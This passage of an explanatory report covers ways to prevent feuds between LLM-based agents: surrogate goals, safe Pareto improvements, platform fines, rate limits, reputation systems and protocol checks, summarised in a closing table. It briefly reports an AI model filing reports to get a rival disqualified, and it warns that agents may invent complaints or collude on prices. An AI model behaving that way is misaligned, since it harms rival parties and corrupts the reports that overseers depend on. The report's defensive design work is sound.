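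Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, used 101 scenarios to test ways of making language models respond to threats against a surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats. A plain instruction worked badly. They got much better results with a three-step method, in which the model checked whether a threat was against the surrogate goal, translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched responses to the two kinds of threat slightly more closely, but it also changed behaviour by about 9 per cent in unrelated situations involving burning money, compared with at most 1 to 5 per cent for the three-step method.

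The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the agents could only give in or refuse. In a longer dispute, it may be unclear which response to a harmless threat corresponds to which response to a real one. A designer can test for failure by making the same threat in harmless and real forms. If the agent gives in to one form more often, the surrogate goal is not working as intended.

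Users may also refuse to take part for fear of weakening their position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants each insist on their own user's favourite meeting time, so no meeting takes place. Each could add a rule to accept an alternative time if their demands clash and both name the same alternative. The paper proves that each side expects to do at least as well with a program that is willing to renegotiate in some such way, assuming the other side will not punish that willingness.

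The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, warns that if failed bargaining no longer hurts users, they may tell their agents to demand more. Their counterparts will expect this and may refuse the arrangement. One remedy is for each agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. A designer could test this by running the agent in both situations and comparing its opening demands.

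Allowing more kinds of agreement could make these methods useful in more situations. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examines agreements in which players promise payments that depend on the result. In the paper's version of Chicken, a game in which each player hopes the other will give way, such payments improved the worst outcome from −9 to −2 for each player. In randomly generated games, improvements were substantially more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods. These methods would not satisfy a user who wants retaliation to hurt, but a user who wants only to deter others would give up very little.

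### Replacing private retaliation with platform rules

The operator of a platform where agents interact can take over some of the punishment. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that operators need to set guardrails in advance, because agents may make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often won't be able to supervise them in real time.

A penalty can remove the need for retaliation. In the bakeries' game, defecting gains an agent at most 2 points. Suppose the landlord fines every defection 2.5 points and gives those points to the other agent. Neither agent then has a reason to defect, so neither needs to retaliate. If one move in a hundred still goes wrong, each averages 2.99 points a round, slightly more than with generous tit for tat. If the landlord notices only half of the defections, the fine has to be more than 4 points. Paying fines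 to victims also gives agents a reason to invent complaints, so the landlord should check how many complaints the logs support.

A rate limit gives people time to step in. At one action a second, two agents with k = 1.1 and a baseline of 1 reach the top of a ten-point scale in eight seconds, but if each may act against the other only once an hour, they take most of a working day. Like a circuit breaker in a financial market, a rate limit doesn't change how strongly the agents react, so if hostility resumes after every pause, the designer has to deal with the reactions themselves. The limit should not apply to harmless messages, such as an explanation or an apology.

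Reputation can deter even people who will never meet the same party again, but it also spreads mistakes. If Ruth's agent mistakes an innocent silence for a snub and reports it, forty other agents could stop dealing with Tomas. Agents can also use reports as weapons, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it asked the vending machine managers to disqualify a rival. A platform should therefore hear the accused agent's side, let old reports expire, and prevent banned agents from returning under new names.

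Software can enforce some rules before a message reaches its recipient. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a layer that checks whether agents' messages follow a negotiation protocol and repairs those that don't. They tested two models, with 30 trials per condition. Both models reached agreement in every trial under a structured protocol, compared with about 97 and 93 per cent of trials in free conversation. Adding the checks made the results less variable.

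That is a small improvement from a high starting point, and the agents were not in a feud. The study also shows that good rules may not produce the intended behaviour. In an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy, one model bid its true value in every trial and the other in only 3.3 per cent. A platform therefore has to test its rules with the models that will use it.

### Matching the method to the setting

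A driving agent rarely meets the same car twice and has no time to consult anyone, so it depends mostly on limits set in advance. Negotiating agents have more time and can explain their actions. Pricing agents need special care because forgiveness and messages between sellers can also support collusion.

| Method | Driving | Trading and pricing | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness | Treat each encounter as new | Use with care, since it can support collusion | Suits parties that deal with each other often |
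| Capped response | Make room, and never brake to punish | Limit the size of each price change and set private price limits | Return well under the harm received, and less with many counterparts |
| Checking first | Slow down safely before judging intent | See whether a rival's price lasts, unless waiting is costly | Ask for an explanation before withdrawing an offer |
| Messages and go-betweens | Use ordinary road signals | Keep competing sellers from discussing prices | Call a truce, then use a go-between or ask the users |
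| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Unsuitable for split-second encounters | Possible only with binding, visible instructions, and never to fix prices | Worth trying where both sides can verify the agents' instructions |
| Platform rules | Traffic law and safety limits in the software | Rate limits and trading pauses | Fines for broken agreements and a fair complaints process |
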